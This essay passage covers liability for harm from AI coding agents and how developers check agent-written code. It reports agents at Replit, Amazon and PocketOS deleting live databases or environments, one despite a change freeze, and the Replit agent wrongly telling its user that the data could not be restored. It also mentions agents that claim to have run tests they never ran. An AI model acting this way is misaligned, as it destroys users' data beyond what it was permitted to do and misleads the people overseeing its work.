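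Anthropic also tells users not to rely on any output or action without independently confirming its accuracy. This is good advice for code, but it is harder to follow for an action such as deleting records, because the records may be gone before the user can check anything, unless the user approves each command in advance.

Businesses usually get somewhat better terms. According to Treude, OpenAI's terms of January 2026 promised to indemnify business customers against claims about output, unless they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant citation, filtering or safety features. Such indemnities cover intellectual property claims, not defects in the code, which is why citations and filters matter.

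Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) show how narrow this protection can be. If another company claimed that the agent's code infringed its copyright, Anthropic would defend the customer and pay any damages the court awarded. If the same code burned a hotel guest, the indemnity would not apply, and any other claim by the customer against Anthropic would be capped at twelve months' fees. The indemnity also excluded claims to the extent that they arose from the customer modifying the output or combining it with other technology, and programmers do at least one of these with most useful code. Anthropic has since replaced that version, but the indemnity still covered only intellectual property claims in the later wording recorded in 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

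The researchers read OpenAI's terms for business customers but only Anthropic's terms for consumers, so much of the contrast between the companies is a contrast between two types of contract. The study can therefore mislead readers into thinking that OpenAI protects its customers while Anthropic caps their claims.

A lawsuit in California may test how far disclaimers protect a tool maker that overstates what its tool can do. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) reports that a business owner relied on defective confidentiality agreements from ChatGPT and accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting its ability to give reliable advice. A faulty agreement is similar to a faulty program, since the customer asked for something that works and then relied on it. If the claim succeeds, a developer who believed a tool maker's advertising could try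 the same argument.

### What the terms cannot do

The guest never agreed to these terms, so they cannot limit what the guest may claim from the tool maker. The guest would still need a legal basis for the claim, such as negligence or product liability.

But terms can decide who ends up paying after the guest sues. In *Thompson v T. Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987), a company hired out an excavator with a driver, whose negligence killed a man. The company was liable to the widow, but the Court of Appeal let it recover the money from the customer under its standard hire terms. A tool maker that had to pay the guest might use an indemnity clause in the same way.

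The heater firm could have trouble getting the tool maker to share the cost of compensating the guest. Under an English statute of 1978, someone who has paid compensation can seek a contribution from anyone else liable for the same damage, but a contract between the two can exclude or limit that right. A liability cap in the firm's contract with the tool maker could therefore defeat the firm's claim, even though the cap doesn't bind the guest.

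### Component or lathe

Lawyers at Shoosmiths explain that under the new European product liability directive, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. If the agent's code is a component, the guest could claim from the tool maker as well as the firm, and the firm could ask the tool maker to cover part of whatever it paid.

The alternative is to treat the coding tool like a machine in a workshop. William Greenman's lathe injured him while he was using it, so its manufacturer had to pay. If the lathe had instead produced a weak table leg and the table had collapsed on a diner, the diner would normally have claimed from the furniture maker, because the lathe, unlike the leg, is not a component of the table.

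The component view has some merit, because the tool maker's model wrote the faulty conversion in the app. The directive excludes mere source code, but that may not rule out this view. According to the German blog KI-Codex, the lawyer Raphael Brenner argues that someone who hands source code to a manufacturer can still be liable as the maker of a defective component. A subcontractor who wrote the heater app's temperature converter would be in that position, and the agent did the same job.

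The lathe is still the better comparison for the heater app, as under the Cyber Resilience Act, because a subcontractor knows that the converter is for heaters, whereas the tool maker supplied only a general means of producing code. The directive is so new that no court has decided the point.

The answer changes if the AI keeps working inside the finished product, for example if the app sends each guest's request to a model that sets the temperature. The model is then part of how the heating works, and Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) lists a service that regulates a smart fridge's temperature as an example of a digital service the directive covers. A developer who builds a model into an app therefore has a better chance of sharing the liability with the model's maker than one who uses the same model to write the app.

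A coding tool is still a product, though, just as a lathe is. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* distinguishes software that is a product in its own right from software that is a component. The guest could argue that a defect in the coding tool led to the burns. KI-Codex reports the view that AI output is not a product but can be a symptom of defective software.

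The guest would find it hardest to show that the tool was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A lathe isn't defective merely because a careless worker can make a thin leg on it, and one unit error in 6,000 lines probably doesn't make a coding tool defective either. The guest would have a stronger case if the tool got half of all conversions wrong, or regularly reported that it had run tests when it hadn't. In that case, a general warning to check everything would not necessarily protect the tool maker from liability under the directive.

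### The Taskforce on AI companies

In England, where product liability law probably doesn't cover pure software, the guest would have to show that the tool maker was negligent. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks this depends on how specialised the AI is. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce thinks a company that trains a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. A company that makes a narrow tool, such as one for reading medical scans, may owe a duty if it knew or should have known that errors in the output were likely, would be hard for radiologists to detect, and would cause harm.

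A coding tool is somewhere between the two. Its maker knows that programmers will use it to write software and that the software will contain errors, but not whether those errors could hurt anyone. Also, anyone with a test phone could have found the heater fault. A tool maker would face a greater risk of liability if its agent kept producing a subtle fault that most competent reviewers miss.

The Taskforce adds that a company may be more likely to have taken on a duty if it has previously issued updates to deal with risks. A&O Shearman finds this somewhat surprising, because it seems to punish companies for making their products safer, but thinks the risks of not updating will probably outweigh the temptation to withhold updates. Most tool makers update their agents all the time, so they would struggle to avoid such a duty anyway.

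The law firm also describes a "squeezed middle", in which a company that builds a coding tool on somebody else's model may owe its customers more than it can recover from the company that trained the model. The heater firm is in a similar position one step further down the supply chain, because it cannot limit its liability for the guest's injury, while the tool maker can limit its liability to the firm.

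### When the agent does the damage itself

So far the harm has come from code that the firm could have tested. When an agent works on a live system, the firm can't test its actions first, so the tool maker's choices matter much more.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out Replit, a platform on which an agent builds and runs software from a user's descriptions. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

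Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its system for undoing changes, and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. According to NDTV, he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit took responsibility for the failure in this way, but it did not necessarily accept legal liability. Its terms of 8 August 2025, less than three weeks after his post, required users to indemnify the company for losses from their use of the platform.

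The repairs show how much control Replit had. Lemkin could have kept his own backup, and he told Fortune that next time he would challenge the agent's claim about the lost data. But only Replit could redesign the platform, and it could protect every customer at once by separating the databases.

Amazon took a different view of a failure involving its own coding agent, Kiro. In February 2026, the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes in mid-December and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour interruption to a system used by Amazon's cloud customers, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that carried the story.

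Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It described the disruption as extremely limited, affecting one cost-tracking tool in one of its 39 regions, and denied the report of a second AI-related outage in its cloud business. It told The Stack, a technology news site, that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action, and that the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected.

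Both explanations can be true. Somebody gave the engineer's role too much access, but if the newspaper's account is right, the agent also chose a drastic way of making a change. Amazon reasonably argues that the same permissions could have caused trouble with any tool. But it also added safeguards afterwards, including mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to a live system, which suggests that the engineer wasn't the only weak point.

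Amazon made Kiro, employed the engineer and ran the system, so calling the outage a user error moved none of the cost to another company. If the engineer had worked for one of Kiro's customers, the same explanation would have moved cost to that customer. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer the user-error explanation.

A similar argument followed outages at Amazon's online shop. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that somebody removed the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI wasn't the cause. It again blamed a user error, but added that the error had spread further than its own systems should have allowed.

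Blame is harder to divide when more suppliers are involved. On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains that PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor, which was running a model from Anthropic, and that the agent deleted the data with a single request to Railway, a cloud provider. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the whole industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it makes those connections safe. Perhaps the easiest precaution would have been for Railway, which made neither the agent nor the model, to ask for confirmation before deleting backups.

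The Taskforce is much more willing to hold AI companies liable in cases like these. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes its view that whoever builds or deploys an AI system is "highly likely" to be liable for harm the system causes by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. After the incidents at Replit and PocketOS, a tool maker would find it hard to claim that it could not foresee an agent deleting a live database. A court could still reduce the damages if the customer ignored instructions or failed to step in when errors first appeared.

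The people with the best argument against the tool maker often have the least to gain from it. Someone whose agent wipes their database is usually the tool maker's customer, so the liability cap in the terms may apply. The cap doesn't apply to the burned guest, but the guest's argument against the tool maker is weaker because the firm had time to test the app.

The client whose bookings disappeared may have no claim against the tool maker. It has no contract with the maker, the European directive excludes data used for work, and English negligence law rarely compensates purely financial loss. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) raises the same problem with a retailer that loses millions in sales because an AI system underestimates Christmas demand. The loss might fall on the retailer, the supplier of the application or the company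 behind the model, and their contracts may well decide which.

### Proposals to change the law

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have helped people prove fault, without making AI companies strictly liable. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output.

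On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about whether to bring such rules back. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people hold the manufacturer liable rather than call the charger innovative. She wants a law that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, already provides a full set of rules.

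Kokalari's reply doesn't deal with compensation. As *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* points out, the AI Act imposes duties on companies before any harm occurs and contains no civil liability rules of its own. A company can break the Act and pay a fine without the victim receiving anything.

Van Sparrentak's comparison is out of date in one respect, because the new product liability directive treats software much as it treats chargers. But the directive does not cover business losses, or an AI that a company is still testing and has not put on the market. Those gaps became more visible in 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems during tests. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

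The disagreement doesn't follow party lines exactly. Axel Voss, a German in Kokalari's group, is among the members who see gaps in the legislation, according to Jahangir's interview with Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents.

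In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability standards to AI tools and restrict the contract terms that AI companies use to limit their liability. By contrast, the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI companies from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided that the companies publish information about how the tools work and where they fail. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

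The RISE Act's idea of disclosure is sensible, since a professional can check a tool's work much better if its maker discloses what it gets wrong. A published rate of unit errors would have helped the heater firm decide what to test. But the guest could not have used it, which is a good reason not to let disclosure cancel the claims of people who never chose the tool.

### Insurance

Much of the case for making developers pay depends on their being able to buy insurance, but some insurers have started to withdraw from this risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that include professional liability, which a freelance programmer would rely on. Other insurers have begun to sell separate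 cover for AI failures.

A freelancer should read the wording of an exclusion closely. A clause about products that use AI might not apply to the heater app, because the finished app contains no AI. A clause about any claim "arising out of" the use of AI could easily apply, because an AI agent wrote the faulty line.

If developers cannot get cover at a reasonable price, there is a stronger case for making tool makers share the cost. But insuring tool makers is also a problem, because a new version of a popular agent might make the same mistake in thousands of apps in the same week, whereas a human programmer's mistake usually affects one project. If 10,000 of those apps each injured someone as badly as the guest, the bill would be two billion euros. For a tool with a million subscribers, that is 2,000 euros per subscriber instead of 20 cents.

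## How much control developers have over AI-written code

How much insurance developers need depends partly on how many faults they can find before delivery. The premise of the argument from lack of control, that developers do not control what an AI model writes, is largely true of individual lines. But developers can influence, check and contain an agent's work in several ways, and researchers have measured how well some of these methods work.

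### Telling the agent what to write

A specification states what a program must do. The heater firm could have specified that the app stores every temperature in Celsius and never sets a room above 28 degrees. This would have made a mix-up over units much less likely. But a specification covers only what its author thought of, and the agent may still fail to follow it.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models reviewed small Python functions, each with one planted bug. Some bugs were textbook mistakes, such as mishandling leap years. Others broke only the conventions of a particular industry. For example, one function called for aircraft maintenance only when both the flying hours and the number of cycles had reached their limits, when either should have been enough. The AI reviewers caught from none to all of the bugs, depending on the model and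 on how clearly the code itself revealed the rule. Each experiment used only five functions, so the detection rates are rough. The result still makes sense, because a reviewer can't detect a violation of a rule it has no information about.

Agents also imitate the code around them. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair asked for the same missing code, but similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version and insecure in the other. Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 91% to 42%. The difference was only 3.4 points when agents built a new web application next to insecure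 ones that they didn't need to consult.

Warning the agents to be careful with existing code, or asking for good security practice, generally reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. When asked to review their own flawed solutions for bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so a developer can find many of these flaws just by asking the agent to check its work. The study deliberately used places where a dangerous mistake was known to be possible, so it doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary work.

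### Reading the code

A reader can find mistakes that are visible in the text, but has more trouble with faults that depend on another file or appear only when the program runs. Reading is also slow. At 300 lines an hour, the heater app would take 20 hours. Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, surveyed 100 developers at five companies, who spent a median of about three hours a week on review. At that rate, one developer would need nearly seven weeks to review the app.

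*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites Michael Fagan's 1976 report that formal inspections could find up to 80% of errors before testing began. Those inspections involved trained moderators, written checklists and face-to-face meetings. Today a colleague usually reads a change alone and approves it.

The best recent measurements of code review are of AI reviewers, but they also provide some evidence about human reviewers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. In half of the cases a human reviewer had caught the bug before the change was merged, and in the other half someone found it afterwards. The AI reviewers were not told that the changes contained bugs, and a review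 counted as a success if the bug was among its top five findings.

The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. Reviewing a change took it about ten minutes and cost about three dollars on average. A model from February 2026 had found 47.7%. Newer models have since appeared, so the current figure is probably higher. On 800 changes from one large company's private code, the AI reviewers did up to 25.5% worse, partly because finding those bugs more often required knowledge of the wider project.

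When the AI reviewer missed a bug, it had usually opened the right file. It opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of the runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Sometimes a description misled it. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model accepted a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the author's summary both described what the condition was supposed to do. An agent that labels a Fahrenheit number "temperature in Celsius" could mislead a reviewer of the heater app in the same way.

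There is little controlled evidence on whether people catch an AI's mistakes. Yang and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which expert developers received AI-generated reviews. The reviews helped them find more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment in which participants repair security flaws. Hidden tests reveal "fake fixes", which pass the visible tests but leave the flaw in place. The researchers expected AI help to lead to more fake fixes. In a pilot with eight doctoral students and an old, small model, the students produced two fake fixes without AI and none with it. Eight people are far too few to support a conclusion, and the main study, planned for 60 freelancers, is still to come.

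### Running tests

Testing can reveal faults that someone reading the code would miss, such as two parts of a program that work separately but fail together. But a test finds a fault only if someone tries the right case and knows the correct result. Testing the heater app with a phone set to Celsius would show nothing wrong. The agent's own test with a Fahrenheit phone would also pass, because the test contains the same mistake as the code.

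In *Recent Changes*, the programmer and author Martin Fowler (2026) calls automated testing problematic when AI agents write both the program and its tests. A common remedy is mutation testing, in which a tool makes small changes to a program and checks whether any test then fails. If none does, the tests are too weak. This works well for finding code that the tests barely examine, but it doesn't show whether an expected answer is right. If the agent's test expects 70 degrees Celsius, changing the program to produce 71 makes the test fail, so the tool would rate the test as strong even if 70 is wrong.

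The firm could avoid the problem by having a person write down a few expected results without looking at the code. For instance, a guest who asks for 70 degrees Fahrenheit should get a room at about 21 degrees Celsius. That takes a minute, and the agent can do everything else.

### Scanning the code automatically

Other tools examine code for known kinds of mistakes. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* describes several that one programmer runs while an agent works, including a type checker, a security scanner, rules about which parts of the program may depend on each other, and a search for passwords left in the code. A type checker checks that a program doesn't mix up different kinds of data. It could have caught the heater fault if the program had treated Fahrenheit and Celsius temperatures as different types, but not if both were plain numbers.

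The security company Veracode has tested code from more than 100 models, and Constantin (2026) reports in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* that the models pass 56% of the security tests. Trent (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* that the pass rate was 55% a year earlier and that GPT-5.5, the best model in the summer 2026 data, reached 68%. Without security guidance, models introduced a detectable flaw from a standard list of web security risks in about 44% of tasks.

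Veracode sells security testing, so it benefits from alarming numbers. Its figures also describe how models write code when nobody mentions security. If Veracode's tests can detect a flaw, a developer can usually detect it too by running a scanner before delivery. The results are therefore stronger evidence that many developers need to use the control they have than that they lack control. Flaws that no scanner recognises are a bigger worry, and the 56% figure doesn't count them.

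### Limiting the damage

Permissions and staged releases help even when nobody has found the fault. A developer can give an agent a copy of a database to work on, deny it the password to the live one, or require approval before it deletes anything. With these limits, the agents at Replit and PocketOS could not have destroyed live data. But limits on an agent don't prevent faults in the code it writes.

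The finished program can also have limits. If the heater itself could not be set above 28 degrees, the mistaken conversion would have made a room stuffy without burning anyone. Engineers have long used simple physical limits like this to protect people from faulty software, and these limits work whether a person or an AI wrote the software.

In a staged release, the firm delivers the app to a few users before everyone else. This works well for faults that appear quickly and do little harm, such as a crash when the app opens, but badly for rare ones. If one guest in 20 has a phone set to Fahrenheit, there is a 60% chance that none of the first ten guests does, and the firm might then release the app everywhere with the fault still in it. If such a guest arrives during the staged release, the firm learns about the fault only after the guest is burned. It could then protect later guests by going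 back to the previous version, and restore the client's bookings from a backup, but it could not undo the injury.

### How often developers check

Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers and found that 96% do not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always verify it before committing it to a project. Some 38% said reviewing it takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's code. Similarly, *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) lists among the main findings of a retreat on the future of software development that verification has replaced code generation as the bottleneck.

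Records of actual work are more informative than surveys. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double the engineers' output within a year. The study estimates the effect of AI by comparing each developer's output before and after that person started using it, adjusting for changes among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

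The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, and the typical change became larger. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the changes. Not all of the increase was due to AI, which the researchers cautiously estimate raised a developer's output by about 50%.

Human review did not keep up with the growing number of changes. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Because the total number of changes also roughly tripled, the number that reached the project without human review grew about ninefold. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026, and the number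 without human review rose from about 11 to about 99.

Yet the share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. The data don't show whether the extra checking by AI made up for the lost human review, whether much of that review had never caught many faults, or whether the faults had not been found yet.

Open-source projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects at 224 organisations. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with such traces. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a small number of very active people seem to account for it. The rate fell below 30% among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, who apparently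 run many agents at once, but it had been only about 50% for this group in early 2024, before agents were in use.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes people made together with AI closed without an explicit review, and that 67.5% of these changes came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. It also reports that such contributions were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members. Ideally, they would get more scrutiny, since people who don't know a project well are more likely to miss the agent's mistakes.

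Some developers no longer look at AI-written code at all. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, the share classed as vibe coding rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% within a few months. The sessions came from users of one new tool, so the rise may partly reflect a change in who was using it.

### What reverts and surveys miss

A revert happens only if someone notices a fault and decides to undo the whole change. If a guest is burned eight months after delivery, the firm will probably just correct the temperature conversion, and the records will show an ordinary bug fix. He and colleagues therefore also looked for bug fixes within 7 or 14 days of a change. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. But this check could miss the temperature fault if no American guest arrived within two weeks.

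The researchers acknowledge that these measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. They reasonably treat their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The company also decided which changes to label as AI-written, and may have used AI for safer changes.

The number of reverts can also grow while the percentage stays steady. At the level of AI use the company reached by April 2026, reverts per developer had risen by a factor of about 1.4, although output had risen by more. That may satisfy a manager who wants productive engineers, but for people who rely on the software, the total number of faults matters more than the number per change.

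Surveys have different weaknesses. Developers may say they review code when they only skim it, and may not know about faults they missed. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. An organisation with one short outage counts the same in that figure as one with 50, and a large organisation would almost certainly have had outages from human-written code too.

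Even detailed records can't show whether anyone understood the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares how people review pull requests from agents and from humans. It counts any change without comments as unreviewed, because its data don't show whether someone read the change carefully without commenting. It measures how active reviewers are, but not how many faults they find.

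### The dispute over unread code

Robert C. Martin, a programmer known as Uncle Bob, has become the best-known defender of not reading AI-written code. He also wrote *Clean Code*, a popular book on how to make programs readable. According to Codeminer42's *Stop Reading AI Code. Start Measuring It. (A Rails Playbook.)*, he argued on 14 April 2026 that people should stop reviewing AI-written code line by line. He said they should instead measure how much of it the tests cover, how complicated it is, how its parts depend on each other, and how well the tests catch errors introduced on purpose, which is called mutation testing.

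On 23 July he went further and said that he read none of the code his agents wrote, because reading it would prevent him from benefiting from their speed. He surrounded them with "extreme constraints", including several kinds of tests and quality measurements, and had very high confidence in the result. Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes him comparing this confidence to trusting a compiler's output, though only "within limits" and if the AI is properly constrained.

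Martin's practice soon changed. *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) quotes a 19 August post in which he said that controlling the agents was hard, focused work that drew on all his engineering skills, even though he barely looked at the code. A few days later he described a cycle in which he runs the program, has an agent diagnose the problems, and then has agents fix them, audit the fixes and repair whatever the audit finds. By October he had also cut back somewhat on his use of constraints, according to the programmer and author Mark Seemann. The July post that people argued about is therefore a poor guide to how Martin works now.

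*No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (2026) describes one camp that insists on reading every line and another that considers reading code a bad habit. Its author, who started programming in 1981, mostly sides with Martin. In *Do you have to know every line of code your agent writes?*, another programmer takes a middle position. He tests an agent's work in every way he can think of, with real data, fake data and no data, and puts in more effort when more would break if the code were wrong.

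Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, starts from Martin's July post. He first wondered how anyone could know that unread code was correct, then realised that reading had never been foolproof, because programmers overlook mistakes in their own code and in their colleagues'. He concludes that a process run entirely by AI only has to be better than the human one. He doesn't claim that this has happened yet, but sees nothing that rules it out.

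He is right about reading. One of his examples of an expensive software failure is the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft NASA lost in 1999 because of a mix-up of units much like the one in the heater app. One program supplied figures in pounds of force and another processed them as metric, even though people wrote the software and other people checked it.

But Seemann also points out that better code is still not perfect, and that somebody still approves the release. He imagines a programmer telling a judge that the AI wrote the bug. The judge replies that the programmer approved the release, and that a court can sentence a person but not an AI. He expects people to take the risk anyway, and compares them to drivers in Denmark, where the authorities approved Tesla's supervised self-driving system in June 2026 on condition that the driver remains responsible.

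Some of the best evidence for Martin's approach comes from a test in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026). The test used 65 defects planted in copies of a scientific program. Each went through automated checks and then to an AI reviewer, which together stopped 64 of them.

There are two reasons not to rely on this result too much. First, most of the defects would have got through without the AI reviewer, so tests and other automatic checks were not enough, and something still had to read the code, even if it was not a person. Second, the researchers chose the defects themselves, and planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise from a misunderstanding nobody has noticed. In the project's real work, a person had to report an indexing error in human-written code that the system trusted.

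Yang and colleagues conclude that their results support letting AI work without human review only on narrow, low-stakes changes. For anything more serious, they want an accountable person to make the final decision. That seems right for now, though the rapid improvement they measured suggests that more kinds of changes will become suitable for AI to make without review.

Martin's method is only as reliable as his constraints. He can safely skip reading the code that converts temperatures if a constraint states in plain words that 70 degrees Fahrenheit means a room at 21 degrees Celsius. But if an agent also wrote that constraint and Martin didn't read it, he has no basis for trusting the code.

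### How many faults get through

Suppose the heater app has ten serious faults, reading the code catches 60% of them, and tests catch half of the rest. Reading would find six, and testing would find two of the remaining four. With 20 hours of reading and a decent set of tests, the firm would still deliver two serious faults.

The firm could by chance do better than these averages, but if each fault independently has a 20% chance of being missed, the chance of finding all ten is only about 11%.

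The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that the tests are as likely to catch a fault the reader missed as any other fault. That assumption fails when the same agent wrote both the code and the tests.

| What the firm does | Serious faults left out of ten |
|---|---|
| Reads the code and runs independent tests | 2 |
| Reads the code, but the tests accept every fault that the reader missed | 4 |
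| Runs independent tests without reading the code | 5 |
| Runs only tests that accept all of the agent's mistakes | 10 |

The employee in the heater case ran only the agent's own tests. The result was probably not quite as bad as in the last row, since an agent's tests do catch slips such as a misspelled name. But they are worst at catching misunderstandings, such as the mix-up over units.

Bugs that are hard for people to catch tend to be hard for AI too, which makes combining human and AI review less effective. In the collection studied by Yang and colleagues, human reviewers had caught half of the bugs, and the best AI reviewer found 71.9% overall. If the two had been independent, they would together have caught 86%. They actually caught 82.1%, because the AI found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught but only 64.2% of those that people had missed. About a quarter more bugs therefore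 escaped both than independence would predict.

An AI writer and an AI reviewer may have even more in common, especially if they use the same model. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) raises this possibility but could not measure it, because its data did not identify the models or the real defects. It proposes planting known faults and comparing reviewers that use the writer's model, a related model or an unrelated one. Until someone does this on a large scale, a developer who wants an independent check should at least use a different company's model and write some of the expected results by hand.

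A second opinion is inexpensive and quick enough that a tight deadline is a poor excuse for skipping it. The typical change in Yang and colleagues' collection had 189 lines. Reviewing 6,000 lines in pieces of that size would cost very roughly 100 dollars and take about five hours, or much less if several reviewers ran at once. An employee with a five o'clock deadline could have started the review at noon and tried the app on a few phones while waiting.

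### Control that developers keep, give up or never had

Developers keep a good deal of control over AI-written code even if they never read it. They decide what to ask for, what the agent may touch, which tests the code must pass, who or what reviews it, and whether to release it. They can do all of this without predicting what the model will write. The premise that developers lack control is therefore false for most of them, although a freelancer working alone has fewer ways to check the code than a company with its own testers.

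Developers give up other kinds of control to save time or money. The company that He and colleagues studied could have required a human review of every change and accepted slower growth. Martin could read his agents' code and chooses not to. Such choices may well be sensible, because the money needed to read a restaurant menu's code line by line would be better spent elsewhere. But a developer who chose not to check the code can't fairly say that nobody could have seen the result.

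Developers never had complete control, even when people wrote all the code. Before AI took over at the company He and colleagues studied, a human reviewer left a written comment on only 39% of changes. Most programs also rely on libraries that nobody on the project has read, and managers have always delivered code that they could not have written or understood.

Coding agents have separated writing code from understanding it. A programmer who typed 6,000 lines would have had to think about temperatures at some point, and a colleague could have asked them later what a particular number meant. Developers used to gain that understanding by writing the code. Now they have to set aside time for it, and it is the first thing they drop when a deadline is close.

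## Negligence, professional care and criminal fault

A developer who skips that work may be negligent. Lack of control is a stronger excuse in negligence than elsewhere in civil law, because the standard is only what a reasonable person would have done. In *Mansfield v Weetabix* (1997), a lorry driver crashed into a shop because an illness he didn't know he had was depriving his brain of sugar. The Court of Appeal held that he was not negligent, since he had no reason to think he was unfit to drive. A driver who knew he was prone to such attacks and set off anyway would be liable, even though he would have no more control over the lorry once an attack began. A developer who knows that coding agents make mistakes is more like the second driver.

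### What the guest has to prove

In a negligence claim, the guest in the heater case would have to establish four things:

- The employee or the firm owed the guest a duty of care.
- They fell below the standard of care that the law required.
- That failure caused the burns.
- Harm of that kind was foreseeable.

If the employee was negligent, the firm is liable as the employer.

The duty of care is the easiest part of negligence to establish. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), May Donoghue said she had fallen ill after finding a decomposed snail in her ginger beer. The bottle was opaque, so nobody could have inspected the drink between the factory and her glass. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer in that position owes the consumer a duty of care. The heater app is much the same, since neither the client nor the guest was going to examine its code. Using an agent doesn't change this.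 A&O Shearman reports the Taskforce's example of a radiologist, who owes the patient a duty whether or not AI helps to read the scan.

Foreseeability is not much harder to establish. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in. It exploded and burned him. Nobody would have predicted the explosion, but it was enough that burns from a lamp were foreseeable. Burns are just as foreseeable when a program controls a heater. The firm could also have foreseen a fault in code that nobody had read. Kemper (2025) was already warning in *When the Vibes Are Off* that vibe coding produces software full of security flaws.

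A developer may have a better argument when an agent fails in a strange way. According to HSF Kramer, the Taskforce's draft accepts that AI can find unexpected ways to achieve an objective, and that a reasonable programmer might not have predicted how it would fail. That argument may be weaker when the agent mixes up units, which is an old and familiar mistake.

### Learned Hand's test

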